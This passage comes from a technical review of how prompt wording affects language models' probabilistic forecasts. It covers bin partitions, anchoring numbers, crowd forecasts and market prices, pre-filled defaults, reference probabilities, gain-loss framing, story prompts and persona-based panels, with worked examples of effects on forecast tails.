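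Fox and Clemen found the effect for continuous quantities as well as separate events. It was weaker when people knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it. Other explanations, such as that naming an event makes it easier to think of, did not fully account for the effect.

There appears to be no published test of partition dependence in language models. We can't assume that they share the human bias, and one result suggests they may not. When Huang and colleagues gave 300 possible airports to Llama-3.3-70B, a single answer left most of them at zero probability. The formula above, with λ at 0.2, would have given every airport at least 0.07%. But that task used named options, and far more of them than any sensible set of forecast bins, so it doesn't establish whether models show the bias in forecasts.

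Rounding could produce a similar effect for a different reason. *Hearsay or Fact?* cites a finding by Xiong and colleagues that models' stated confidence is usually a multiple of five. If a model fills in bins the same way, the smallest nonzero probability it can give a bin is 5%. A tail covered by one bin might then receive 5%, while the same tail split into three bins might receive 15%, or nothing if the model rounds all three down to zero.

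When a forecast is split into bins, the probabilities must add up to 100%. Jhang compared ways of asking for the probabilities of three options, exactly one of which had to be true. When the models were told that the total must be 100%, the average error after rescaling was 8.67 points. Without that instruction, the error after rescaling was 7.40. Asking about each option in a separate call gave 6.96, which was not reliably better than the single call without the instruction. None of these changes clearly improved how often the models favoured the right option. The benefit of dropping the instruction is small, but rescaling afterwards requires no extra model calls.

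The answer scale matters more. In a related experiment, Jhang had models answer on a scale of 0 to 13 or 0 to 15 instead of 0 to 100, and average errors rose by 7 to 12 points. Percentages are safer for bins, even though models tend to round them.

Comparisons between prompts should use identical bins, because a change in the bins could be mistaken for an effect of the wording. For an important threshold, one can ask for the probability above it as a single bin, then ask again with that bin split into several. If the total above the threshold changes substantially, the bins are influencing the forecast.

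## Numbers suggested in the prompt

A request for a forecast often contains numbers that aren't part of the question. Someone who asks how many thousand units a product will sell next month might mention a colleague's guess, quote a forecasting tournament or paste in a form that already has 150 in the answer box. Psychologists call such a number an anchor when answers move towards it. In a 1974 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman showed people a number from a wheel of fortune and asked what percentage of UN members were African countries. The median guess was 25% after the wheel showed 10 and 45% after it showed 65.

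The wheel carried no information about the UN, so any movement towards its number was a mistake. Other numbers deserve some weight:

| Number in the prompt | Example | What a careful forecaster would do |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant number | A slot machine stopped on 150 | Ignore it |
| Plausible guess | A colleague expects 150 | Move a little, depending on the colleague's record |
| Crowd forecast or market price | The tournament median is 150 | Move further, and usually become more certain |
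| Pre-filled default | The answer box already contains 150 | Find out whether anyone chose it for a reason |
| Reference probabilities | Lightning kills 1 person in 300,000 | Use them to understand the scale, without moving towards them |

Studies of language models mostly measure how far the centre of the answer moves. This leaves out much of what a risk manager needs, because the same shift in the centre can occur with very different tails.

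### One shift of the mean, three shapes

Suppose a model's sales forecast is a normal curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30. The user then adds the number 150 to the prompt, and the mean rises to 110. At least three processes could produce that shift.

**Weighing.** The model treats 150 as a noisy reading of the true value, with a standard deviation of 60. Bayes' rule for normal distributions weights each source by one over its variance, so the original forecast, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30, counts four times as much as the reading. The new mean is (4 × 100 + 150)/5 = 110. The new variance is 1/(1/900 + 1/3,600) = 720, so the new standard deviation is 26.8.

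**Sliding.** The whole curve moves 10 units to the right and keeps its standard deviation of 30.

**Copying.** The model answers as before in 80% of runs and copies the suggested 150 in the other 20%. The mean across runs is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 150 = 110. The variance is 0.8 × 900 from the spread within the ordinary runs plus 0.8 × 0.2 × 50² from the difference between the two kinds of run. The total is 1,120, which gives a standard deviation of 33.5.

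| Process | Mean | Standard deviation | 90% interval | Chance below 50 | Chance above 170 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No number in the prompt | 100 | 30 | 51 to 149 | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| Weighing | 110 | 26.8 | 66 to 154 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Sliding | 110 | 30 | 61 to 159 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Copying | 110 | 33.5 | 54 to 150 | 3.8% | 0.8% |

Copying gives the widest distribution by standard deviation but the thinnest upper tail. Every copied answer is 150, well below 170, and copying lowers the probability of all other values. A company estimating its chance of selling more than 170,000 units would therefore get a lower probability than in the original forecast, even though the mean had risen. Comparing medians would not reveal this, because the median is 109.6 with copying and 110 with the other two processes.

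Copying can also narrow a distribution if it happens often enough. In this example, the standard deviation peaks at 34 when the model copies the anchor in about a third of runs, returns to 30 when it copies in 64% of runs, and drops to 8 when it copies in 98%. Knowing that a model copies the anchor is therefore not enough to tell whether its forecasts become wider or narrower.

Of the three processes, only weighing justifies more certainty, and only if the number contains information. If 150 was picked at random, reducing the standard deviation from 30 to 26.8 is unjustified. The formula also narrows the forecast by the same amount however surprising the number is. A reading of 300 would move the mean to 140 and still leave a standard deviation of 26.8, whereas a forecaster who doubted the source might reasonably widen the range.

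### Irrelevant numbers

Experimenters like to use irrelevant numbers because a model should ignore them. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested 11 models on 100 questions. For 40 of them, the prompt opened with the result of a slot machine or something similar. For the other 60, the model first had to judge whether the answer was higher or lower than a given figure (for example, whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords) and then give its own number.

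For the higher-or-lower questions, they used a standard measure of strength:

anchoring index = (median after high anchor − median after low anchor)/(high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect on the median, and 1 means the median moved as far as the anchors did. People typically score between 0.4 and 0.6. Huang, Bie and colleagues counted a question as anchored when the index exceeded 0.4 and the difference was statistically significant, and they used a similar rule for the slot-machine questions. The share of anchored questions ranged from 22% for Qwen3-235B in its reasoning mode to 60.5% for a tiny Qwen2.5 model. Slot-machine numbers affected Qwen3-235B on 5% of questions, compared with 33% for higher-or-lower comparisons. Newer models have since replaced all 11 models in the study.

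For most models the researchers collected 100 answers to each prompt, which is enough to detect a large change in run-to-run spread. But they discarded the highest and lowest 15% of answers before the analysis, and the index compares only medians. Trimming could hide copying completely, because if a model with the sales forecast above copied 150 in 10% of runs, about 14% of its answers would be 150 or higher, and all of those would be discarded.

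The measure for the slot-machine questions averages the relative gap between answers given with and without the number. Two answers to an identical prompt usually differ too, so ordinary run-to-run variation raises the measure. A separate significance test reduces the risk of mistaking that variation for an effect, but the size of the gap doesn't show how far the centre moved or whether the spread changed.

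Prompts meant to remove the anchoring effect had mixed results in two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Asking the models to think carefully didn't help. Adding relevant background knowledge raised the share of anchored questions for Llama from 35% to 51%. A two-stage prompt, in which the model set a standard for rethinking before it answered, cut Llama's share to 25% but left Qwen's at about 40%.

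#### Token distributions under an anchor

Token probabilities could show the shape of the distribution directly. Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, used them with six Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. One question described a slot machine stopping on 64 or 79 and asked for Gandhi's age at death. The researchers scored nine candidate ages and converted the scores into a distribution. They then compared it with the distribution without the slot machine by measuring total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

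This measure detects any change in a forecast's shape but doesn't show which change occurred. In the sales example, the distance from the original forecast is about 0.15 after weighing, 0.13 after sliding and 0.20 after copying. A result of 0.15 could come from a forecast that became narrower or one that only moved. Owusu and Feldman used the mean of the nine candidates to confirm the direction of movement, but they didn't report a width.

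The study's main finding is that the anchor moved forecasts less when the model's original distribution was more concentrated, meaning that the top candidate had a higher probability. An increase of one standard deviation in that probability went with a drop of about 0.04 in total variation distance. Accuracy made no detectable difference, so confident wrong forecasts moved about as much as confident correct ones. The results held when the set grew from 50 questions to 99.

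Some of this is probably arithmetic. Suppose a number in the prompt doubles the odds of the matching answer. An answer that started at 20% rises to 33%, a gain of 13 percentage points, while one that started at 0.5% gains only about half a point. The same change in odds therefore moves the forecast less when the distribution is already concentrated on other answers. Whatever the cause, a stray number is likely to distort the most widely spread forecasts the most.

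High anchors also had more influence than low ones, but the design can't test whether they produce heavier upper tails. In the Gandhi question, the candidate ages run from the low anchor, 64, to the high anchor, 79, so the model could not assign probability to ages above the high anchor.

*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) avoided that limit by scoring every whole percentage from 0 to 100. Its questions were variations on the 1974 UN question, with anchors of 10 and 65 in the standard version. Across six models, the expected value typically rose by about 7 percentage points, compared with 20 in the original human experiment. The scores could be used to calculate a standard deviation or tail probability under each anchor, but the study compares the anchors by expected value. The models ranged from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B and were very weak by current standards.

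#### Inside the model

In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) looked for the internal connections that carry an anchor's influence. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple choice with nine options, including the correct answer and both anchors. For each anchored prompt, they made a control by replacing the anchor with a string of Xs. They measured how the anchor changed m, the log of the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the probability of the anchor's answer.

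In the instruction-tuned Qwen model, a high anchor lowered m by 7.1 on average, which divides that ratio by about 1,200, but the expected value rose by only 20% of the range of the options. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, m fell by 1.4, which divides the ratio by about four, and the expected value rose by 2%. The odds between two answers can change a lot while the mean changes modestly, especially when one of the answers was very unlikely to begin with.

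To find the pathways, the researchers ran the control prompt, kept the activity in selected connections and replaced the rest with activity from the anchored prompt. If m stayed close to its control value, the selected connections accounted for most of the anchor's effect. Their best method recovered most of the gap with a small part of the network. Low and high anchors acted through nearly the same connections within a model, though instruction tuning changed which connections mattered most.

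A shared pathway is consistent with a mechanism that raises the probability of any number in the prompt, which would resemble copying. But sliding would also make the anchor's answer more competitive, so m does not distinguish the two mechanisms. As in the Gandhi question, the answer options did not cover the tails beyond the anchors.

Whether researchers find an anchoring effect at all can depend on how they test for it, so *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) examines the effect under 2,430 combinations of model, wording and analysis.

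### The same number from a "reliable" source

The studies above used numbers that a model should ignore. Jhang tested whether models distinguish such numbers from informative ones by presenting the same figures in two ways. One prompt attributed the figure to an unrelated random-number generator, and the other to a "reliable reference source". The high figure was the true answer multiplied by 1.5, and the low figure was the true answer divided by 1.5. The anchoring index was calculated with logarithms, so an index of 1 meant that the estimates given after the high and low figures differed by the same factor as the figures themselves, 2.25.

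The models responded very differently to the random figures. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol gave a single estimate, the figures barely changed it. The small Qwen3-8B had an index of about 0.95, so its estimate after the high figure was more than twice its estimate after the low one. The models also differed in how much more weight they gave to the "reliable" source.

A small response to the reliable source isn't necessarily a failure, since both figures were wrong and a model that knows the answer has good reason to reject them. Several of the stronger models seemed to know many of the answers in preliminary tests. Forecasting next month's sales is harder because no model can know the answer, and the source's record is often the only evidence available.

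Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one lowered Qwen3-8B's anchoring index for random figures from 0.95 to 0.34, but raised gpt-oss-120b's from 0.04 to 0.20. Users therefore can't rely on asking for several estimates to remove the influence of a random number in the prompt.

These results all describe the centre of the forecasts. Jhang also calculated how far apart the five estimates were on the log scale, but planned that analysis only after seeing the main results, so it isn't a proper test of whether a "reliable" figure narrows a forecast more than a random one.

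### Crowd forecasts and market prices

*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) tested how GPT-4 and Claude 2 respond to a crowd forecast, which is the kind of number that ought to change a model's answer. This is the only experiment here that measured the width of a model's stated range before and after the number appeared. Both models are now mainly of historical interest.

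The 31 yes/no questions came from a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus that ran from October 2023 to January 2024. They covered subjects from interest rates to space travel. Each model answered every question three times, giving a range for the probability, such as 30% to 45%. The researchers then gave it the median forecast of the human crowd and asked it to revise its range if appropriate. They treated the midpoint of the range as the model's forecast and scored it with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where lower is better.

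| | GPT-4 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average width before seeing the crowd median (percentage points) | 17.75 | 11.67 |
| Average width after | 14.22 | 8.28 |
| Brier score before | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Brier score after | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Brier score of a plain average of the first forecast and the crowd median | 0.13 | 0.14 |

When the crowd median lay inside the model's first range, both models narrowed their ranges, by 20% and 29%. Both models became more accurate. The size of their revisions was roughly proportional to the gap between their first forecast and the crowd's, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.87. Schoenegger and colleagues conclude that the models appropriately reduced their uncertainty when the crowd's forecast agreed with theirs.

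The amount of narrowing is reasonable on some assumptions. Under the weighing formula, the weight given to the new number equals 1 − (new width / old width)². GPT-4's narrowing corresponds to a weight of 36% on the crowd and Claude 2's to 50%, neither of which is excessive for the median of a large tournament.

But the formula assumes that the model's errors are independent of the crowd's. Both relied on public information, so they were probably often wrong in the same direction. Averaging two equally good forecasts with independent errors reduces the standard deviation of the error by 29%, which happens to match Claude 2's narrowing. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the reduction is only 13%.

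The experiment also had no condition in which the model reconsidered its range without seeing a new number. A model might narrow its range whenever it gets a second turn, because it has already given its reasons and treats the follow-up as a request for a firmer answer. The wording of the follow-up could also have contributed, since it included a statement that single forecasters rarely beat crowds and a warning against relying too much on the crowd.

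There is also no direct way to check whether the narrower ranges were justified. The prompt asked for a "best range" without specifying a confidence level, and whether an event happened doesn't reveal whether its true probability was inside the range. The improvement in Brier score supports moving the midpoint but doesn't establish that the ranges should have shrunk by a fifth or more.

For both models, a plain average of the model's first forecast and the crowd median scored significantly better than the forecast the model revised after seeing that median. The models may have given the crowd too little weight, or about the right weight on average but with too much variation between questions. Either way, they narrowed their ranges without fully using the information that justified narrowing.

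Schoenegger and colleagues' interpretation is plausible, since a forecaster who learns that a good crowd agrees should become somewhat more certain. But the models may simply tend to express more certainty on a second attempt, and the evidence can't distinguish between these explanations. It is safer for users to assume that part of the narrowing was unjustified.

#### Newer systems with a market price

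More recent work has put market prices in prompts, but it measures accuracy and point probabilities. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that had a Brier score of 0.075 with access to the market price, compared with 0.096 for the price alone. The best language-model forecaster in an earlier study by Karger and colleagues also had the price in its prompt, but it scored 0.109 on the same questions, worse than the price alone. Language models seem to have become better at using crowd forecasts since the experiment with GPT-4 and Claude 2, although these results come from different systems as well as different models.

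Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested a search-based forecasting system with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4. Putting the market price in the prompt substantially improved accuracy on questions from prediction markets. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the system scored slightly better than the market price, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

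Murphy also reports that run-to-run spread fell for two models when they kept a structured summary of the evidence and the current probability, updated after every search. On the market questions, the standard deviation across five runs dropped from 9.4 to 3.0 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 10.5 to 3.2 for Gemini 3 Flash. The prompt included the market price both with and without the summary, so the price doesn't explain the drop. For GPT-5.4, the summary slightly increased the spread.

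The system raises any submitted forecast below 2% to 2% and lowers any above 98% to 98%, so it can't show how a market price affects very small probabilities. If a market puts an event at 0.3%, the lowest forecast the system can submit is nearly seven times as high.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compared models' forecasts with the market prices in their prompts. Most models stayed close to the market overall, but some, such as Llama 4 Scout, gave lower probabilities than the market to outcomes priced as almost certain. GPT-5 and Grok 4 were also cautious, but followed the price more closely across the range.

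For a yes/no event, that caution changes the tail. If the market probability of an outcome is 97% and the model's forecast is 90%, the model gives a 10% chance that the outcome won't happen, more than three times the market's 3%. The comparison covers only outcomes that did happen, so any caution looks like an error, though it would have looked better on near-certain outcomes that didn't happen.

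None of these studies compared ranges or sets of quantiles elicited with and without the price. No published study appears to have repeated Schoenegger and colleagues' width measurement on current models, or for quantities such as sales or prices. A user with a crowd forecast can avoid the problem by first getting the model's distribution in a separate call that doesn't mention the crowd. The user can then combine the two with a known weight and see how much of any narrowing comes from the combination.

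### Pre-filled defaults

A default is a value that stands unless someone changes it. Forecasting software creates one whenever it gives a model last quarter's figure in the field meant for the new forecast. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026) measured how much probability a default attracts. It is the most direct evidence on copying, though the task was choosing moves in games.

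Seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4, played two games. In the extraction game, each of four players decided how many tokens, from 0 to 30, to take from a shared pool that overuse would destroy. In the contribution game, each player decided how many of 30 tokens to give towards a common target of 60. The researchers read the token probabilities of each possible choice with and without a default. Net pull is the change in the probability of the default value when the default is present, so a net pull of 0.5 means an increase of 50 percentage points.

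| How the prompt described the default | Net pull, extraction game | Net pull, contribution game |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-selected, but the player can change it | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Pre-filled, and the player may keep it or choose another | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Shown by default, with an invitation to select any number | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| Suggested by the system | 0.70 | 0.32 |

These are averages over models that behaved very differently. GPT-5.4 often followed defaults in the extraction game and rarely did in the contribution game, while Llama 3.3 did the reverse. Minor rewording could also greatly change a single model's distribution. In one case the default was 26 tokens, a value that none of the game's strategic benchmarks supports. GPT-5.4 gave it a probability of 0.27 when the prompt called it "pre-selected" and 0.88 when the prompt called it "pre-filled".

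When its effect is strongest, the default almost eliminates the spread. GPT-5.1 put 98% on 26 tokens under the "pre-selected" wording, so the standard deviation was at most 3.6 tokens on a scale from 0 to 30, wherever the other 2% went. A default with a weaker effect can widen the distribution by splitting it between the default and the model's original choice. Montero-Porras and colleagues didn't report standard deviations, so the average effect on spread is unknown.

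Defaults also gained probability when they matched the choice the model already favoured. In the extraction game, such defaults gained 25 percentage points on average, compared with 58 for defaults that differed from the favoured choice. A matching default should make the model more certain only if someone chose it for a reason, and the prompts gave no such reason.

The method may understate how defaults affect wide distributions. The interface returned only the five most likely tokens at each position, and the researchers excluded cases where the visible answers covered less than 90% of the probability. This made them more likely to exclude cases where a model spread its probability over many values. They also turned off reasoning in the GPT models, and reasoning has tended to reduce anchoring in other experiments.

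Jhang's results on recent models suggest that explicitly stating where a default came from can weaken its effect. In 32 everyday decisions, the models gave the probability that one of two options was better for someone. Some prompts described one option as a default that had been set at random. Several of the average effects were small, and no test confirmed an effect. When an independent adviser who had reviewed the person's circumstances recommended the option, the probability moved by more than 5 percentage points for every model.

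The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. Given both results, software that has to show the model a previous value should, as a precaution, label the value and its source in the background information and leave the answer field empty.

### Lists of reference probabilities

Very small probabilities are hard to express, so some questionnaires list familiar risks for comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which ran a tournament on threats to human survival, found that answers can differ enormously when such a list is included. In its public survey, 912 college graduates gave a median probability of 5% that humanity would go extinct by 2100. Experts gave 6% and superforecasters, people with an outstanding forecasting record, gave 1%.

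In a follow-up with people from the same survey, FRI first gave ten examples of probabilities, including 1 in 2 for tails on a coin flip, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president. Respondents then filled in X in a "1-in-X" chance. The median for human extinction was 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower than before. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

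The drop from 5% to 1 in 15 million is 13.6 units in log odds, about six times the drop from 1% to 0.1%. If a language model's forecasts shifted even a tenth as much, question format could affect its probability for a rare event more than any other aspect of wording.

The list of examples may not explain the whole difference in answers, because FRI's follow-up survey also changed the format from percentages to 1-in-X. People who answer in percentages tend to choose whole numbers, so 1% is the smallest convenient answer above zero. The 1-in-X format has no such floor, and it may remind people of lotteries and freak accidents even without a list. Separating the two effects would require four versions of the question, with each format shown both with and without the examples.

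Medians also don't show how the answers were distributed. If slightly more than half the respondents wrote a tiny probability and the rest still wrote 10%, the median would be tiny but the average would be close to 5%. A decision maker who averaged the answers would then see little change.

In the comments on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an FRI employee wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected the tournament's participants to be less susceptible to it, since most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. That is reasonable, but even a much weaker effect could change an estimate by a factor of a hundred.

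According to FRI's plans for later research in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, people usually treat a tiny probability as zero but give it too much weight once asked to think about it. If so, neither 5% nor 1 in 15 million is obviously the respondents' real belief, and the survey can't determine which is closer to the truth.

No one appears to have published a version of this experiment with language models. Models share at least one of the suspected causes, since they also tend to give round percentages. They may convert between formats better than the public does, and their training data contains many comparisons with lightning and lotteries. Until someone tests them, it is unsafe to compare a percentage from one prompt with a 1-in-X answer from another, or to assume that a list of rare events only clarifies the scale. A user who needs the probability of an extreme outcome can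 ask for it in each format in separate calls, without examples, and treat a large gap between the answers as a sign that neither is reliable.

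## Framing, assigned roles and instructions about caution

A prompt can change a forecast without suggesting a number, for example by describing the same odds as a chance of success or a chance of failure, asking the model to answer as a central bank economist, or warning it against overconfidence. Most studies of such wording record only one probability, point forecast or confidence score per question, so they provide more evidence about the centre of a forecast than about its spread.

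### Chance of success or chance of failure

Suppose someone is considering investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. They could tell a model that the investment has a 60% chance of a positive financial outcome, or a 40% chance of not having one. Psychologists call this choice of wording gain-loss framing. The odds are the same either way, so the model should give the same advice.

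In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 240 decisions of this kind about health, money, careers and legal disputes. Each decision had a 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% chance of a good outcome and came in a gain version and a loss version. The models, which included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, recommended "yes", "no" or "uncertain". They also rated the risk of the action and their confidence in the advice on scales from 1 to 5 whose points were not defined.

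The recommendation differed between the two versions in 32.4% of cases. Only 0.6% of cases were direct reversals between yes and no. The most common change was from "uncertain" in the gain version to "no" in the loss version. On average, the loss version raised the risk rating by 0.285 points, about 7% of the distance from 1 to 5. The size of the effect depended heavily on the odds:

| Percentage in the gain version | Percentage in the loss version | Change in risk rating (loss minus gain) | Change in self-rated confidence (loss minus gain) |
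|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | +0.535 | +0.794 |
| 40% | 60% | +0.287 | +0.555 |
| 60% | 40% | +0.209 | +0.194 |
| 80% | 20% | +0.109 | −0.138 |

Confidence rose most where the loss version contained a much larger number than the gain version, and it fell slightly where the loss version's number was much smaller. The models may have responded partly to the size of the number, as they do to an anchor. But a 20% chance of success is also a good reason to say no, and the loss wording may make that reason more noticeable. The design can't separate these explanations, because the loss version's number always falls as the chance of success rises.

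The effect persisted when the scenarios were reworded. Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 of them in conversational language and ran each three times on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The risk rating rose by an average of 0.363 points with both the original and the conversational wording. That is higher than the seven-model average mainly because GPT-4o-mini, the most susceptible model, accounted for a third of the answers instead of a seventh. The framing effect was much larger than run-to-run variation. With the conversational wording, answers to the gain and loss versions disagreed 34% of the time, compared with 7% for repeated answers to an identical prompt.

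One objection is that the two versions don't carry quite the same information, because a person who mentions the chance of failure may be hinting at doubts. A human adviser might reasonably be somewhat more cautious in response, but that is a weak reason for a model that is given the exact odds to do the same.

Two remedies reduced the framing effect. Stating both probabilities in one sentence cut disagreement from 34% to 7% and removed the change in the risk rating. This was bound to work, because it made the gain and loss prompts identical, leaving only run-to-run variation. A harder test kept the original framing and told the model to work out both probabilities before giving advice. Disagreement fell only to 23%, and the change in the risk rating to 0.154. Rewriting the odds to give both probabilities is therefore safer than asking the model to ignore how someone phrased them.

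These results don't measure the spread of a forecast, because the prompt supplied the probability, and an event with a 60% chance has a variance of 0.24 however it is described. The confidence rating was about the advice, so a model can become surer that someone shouldn't invest without changing its view of the possible returns. The rating is doubtful even as a measure of confidence in the advice. Three people rated 140 pairs of replies without knowing which version of the prompt had produced each one. They judged that replies to the loss version presented the action as riskier, but found no significant difference in how certain the replies sounded.

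The equivalent test in forecasting is to ask for the probability that costs will exceed a threshold and, in a separate call, the probability that they won't. If the model answers 4% and 93%, the tail probability is 4% by the first answer and 7% by the second. Someone who asked only one of the questions would not see the discrepancy.

### Forecasts inside a story

Some users ask for predictions as fiction, partly because earlier work suggested that stories could elicit knowledge that direct questions didn't. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, compared a story prompt with a direct one, using 12 models and 334 yes/no questions from Metaculus. The story prompt asked for a script, set on the day the answer became known, in which the forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discussed the event. Both prompts included the same news articles, and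 each model answered five times. The scores below are Brier scores for the median answer, where lower is better.

| Model | Direct request | Story |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.135 | 0.199 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.154 | 0.184 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.181 | 0.235 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 0.180 | 0.269 |
| GPT-4o | 0.188 | 0.194 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.192 | 0.187 |

Eleven of the 12 models forecast less accurately with the story framing. On another 130 questions, ten did worse, although o3's decline was small enough to be due to chance. DeepSeek v3 scored worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50% to every question.

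The calibration results are more informative about uncertainty. With the story prompt, the two Claude Sonnet models gave about 50% to events that happened about 80% of the time. For a yes/no event, a 50% forecast implies a variance of 0.25, compared with 0.16 for an 80% forecast. This is surprising because the prompt described the two forecasters in the story as never wrong, which might have been expected to push the answers towards 0% and 100%. When asked directly, models were typically overconfident, especially about events to which they gave high probabilities.

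However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fiction, because Lu's direct prompt also told the model that it was a superforecaster, asked it to consider what might move the forecast up or down, and requested a range before the final probability. Any of these could have contributed to the difference. The models are all from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may handle stories better. Anyone who uses a model to write scenarios can avoid the problem by asking for the probabilities separately and directly.

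### Forecasting as an economist

Assigning a persona can change a model's answer, and a large set of personas resembles a panel of experts. In *Prompting for Policy*, Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) used an unusually large set of 2,368 personas to imitate the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters. They selected the personas from about 370 million short descriptions of people, keeping those that concerned monetary policy in Europe and expressed no opinion. GPT-4o forecast inflation, core inflation, economic growth and unemployment as each persona for 50 quarterly rounds of the survey, from 2013 to 2025. For comparison, it also produced 100 sets of forecasts per round without a persona.

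The personas made no detectable difference to accuracy. The typical error differed by 0.01 percentage points between the two conditions, which could easily be chance. The panel's median forecast was about as accurate as the human panel's, but its members disagreed far less:

| Forecast | Standard deviation among personas (percentage points) | Standard deviation among human forecasters (percentage points) |
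|---|---|---|
| Inflation, next year | 0.041 | 0.243 |
| Inflation, long term | 0.009 | 0.210 |
| Economic growth, next year | 0.048 | 0.257 |
| Unemployment, next year | 0.046 | 0.296 |

These are medians across survey rounds. The prompt asked for one decimal place, so a standard deviation of 0.041 could mean that 79% of the personas gave one figure and the other 21% all gave a second figure 0.1 higher or lower.

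The design helps explain why the personas agreed so closely. Every persona saw the same central bank press release and recent economic data, and the prompts included past medians from the human survey, which could act as anchors. The selection process also removed personas with strong views, such as an economist described as optimistic about growth. Personas can disagree more when they differ in relevant ways. Iadisernia and Camassa cite work by Zarifhonarvar in which personas with different political leanings gave inflation forecasts with a partisan slant.

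Hansen and colleagues reached a different conclusion about accuracy. They imitated the equivalent US survey with personas based on the education, employers and roles of its actual participants. Replacing these personas with a generic forecaster made the forecasts less accurate. Detailed profiles of real forecasters may therefore improve accuracy where generic descriptions of economists don't, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

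It is also unclear whether the personas added any disagreement. GPT-4o ran at a temperature of 1, so its forecasts would have varied somewhat even without them. The published comparison covers the two groups' errors but not the spread of their forecasts within each round. The almost identical error distributions are only weak evidence that the personas had little effect on spread, because they pool many years and variables and so mostly reflect how far the economy departed from everyone's expectations.

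#### Why variety among personas is not forecast uncertainty

Disagreement between personas corresponds to the variance between their answers. Even if personas disagreed as much as human experts, this wouldn't measure the uncertainty within any one forecast, which a survey of point forecasts leaves out.

From 2013 to 2023, the median persona forecast of the following year's inflation missed by 0.95 percentage points on average, about 23 times the standard deviation among the personas. Treating that standard deviation as the forecast's uncertainty and assuming a bell curve would give a 90% interval of plus or minus 0.07 points. The human panel's median missed by 1.00 point on average, about four times the standard deviation among its members, so disagreement was a poor measure of uncertainty for both groups.

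Suppose each persona's forecast had also come with a standard deviation of 1 point. The combined variance would be 1² + 0.041², or about 1.002, and the combined standard deviation would be 1.00. Nearly all the uncertainty would come from the spread within each forecast, so one persona would have been enough to obtain it.

More colourful roles can lead to the opposite mistake. If an optimist forecasts growth of 3% and a pessimist forecasts 1%, each with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, pooling them equally gives a standard deviation of about 1.02 points. Most of that spread comes from the user's decision to invent an optimist and a pessimist. Human experts may disagree because they have different information or models of the economy, whereas two personas given the same documents use the same language model and the same information. This matters for simulated expert panels in risk assessment,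 which a later section covers.

Iadisernia and Camassa left full probability distributions to future work, although the survey they imitated collects them. Repeating the experiment with those distributions would show whether telling a model "you are an economist" changes the uncertainty in its forecasts.

#### Expert roles and heavier tails

An older study, *Had enough of experts?* (Selby, Iwashita and colleagues, 2024), did ask models for complete distributions. It examined whether models could supply priors, the distributions a statistician assumes before seeing any data. One task came from a study that had interviewed six psychology researchers about typical effect sizes in their fields. The models answered similar questions in the role of an expert, a conference of experts or a non-expert. Some prompts also told them to follow SHELF, a formal procedure for obtaining distributions from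 human experts.

Some models gave a t distribution, a bell-shaped curve whose tails get heavier as its degrees of freedom, ν, decrease. Mistral 7B always used ν = 30 and Llama 70B always used ν = 5. The other models tended to use lower values, and therefore heavier tails, when the prompt assigned an expert role, simulated a conference or mentioned SHELF.

Such a change can greatly alter the tails while barely affecting the middle of the distribution. Suppose the centre is an effect size of 0.2 and the curve's scale parameter is also 0.2. Lowering ν from 30 to 5 widens the interquartile range only from 0.27 to 0.29, but raises the probability of an effect above 1.0 from 0.02% to 0.5%, about 27 times as much. These settings are made up, but they show why comparing medians and quartiles could miss the effect of an expert role.

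The evidence that the role caused the change is weak. Selby and colleagues compared the curves by eye, without estimating the effect, and the results differed more between models than between tasks. The specific field of expertise made no noticeable difference. It is also unclear whether the heavier tails were better, because the study compared them with human opinion instead of outcomes. The models are very old, and estimating a typical effect size in psychology isn't the same as forecasting a future event. The study is still a useful reminder that a role can affect the tails even when, as with the economists, it doesn't move the centre.

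### Telling a model to be calibrated

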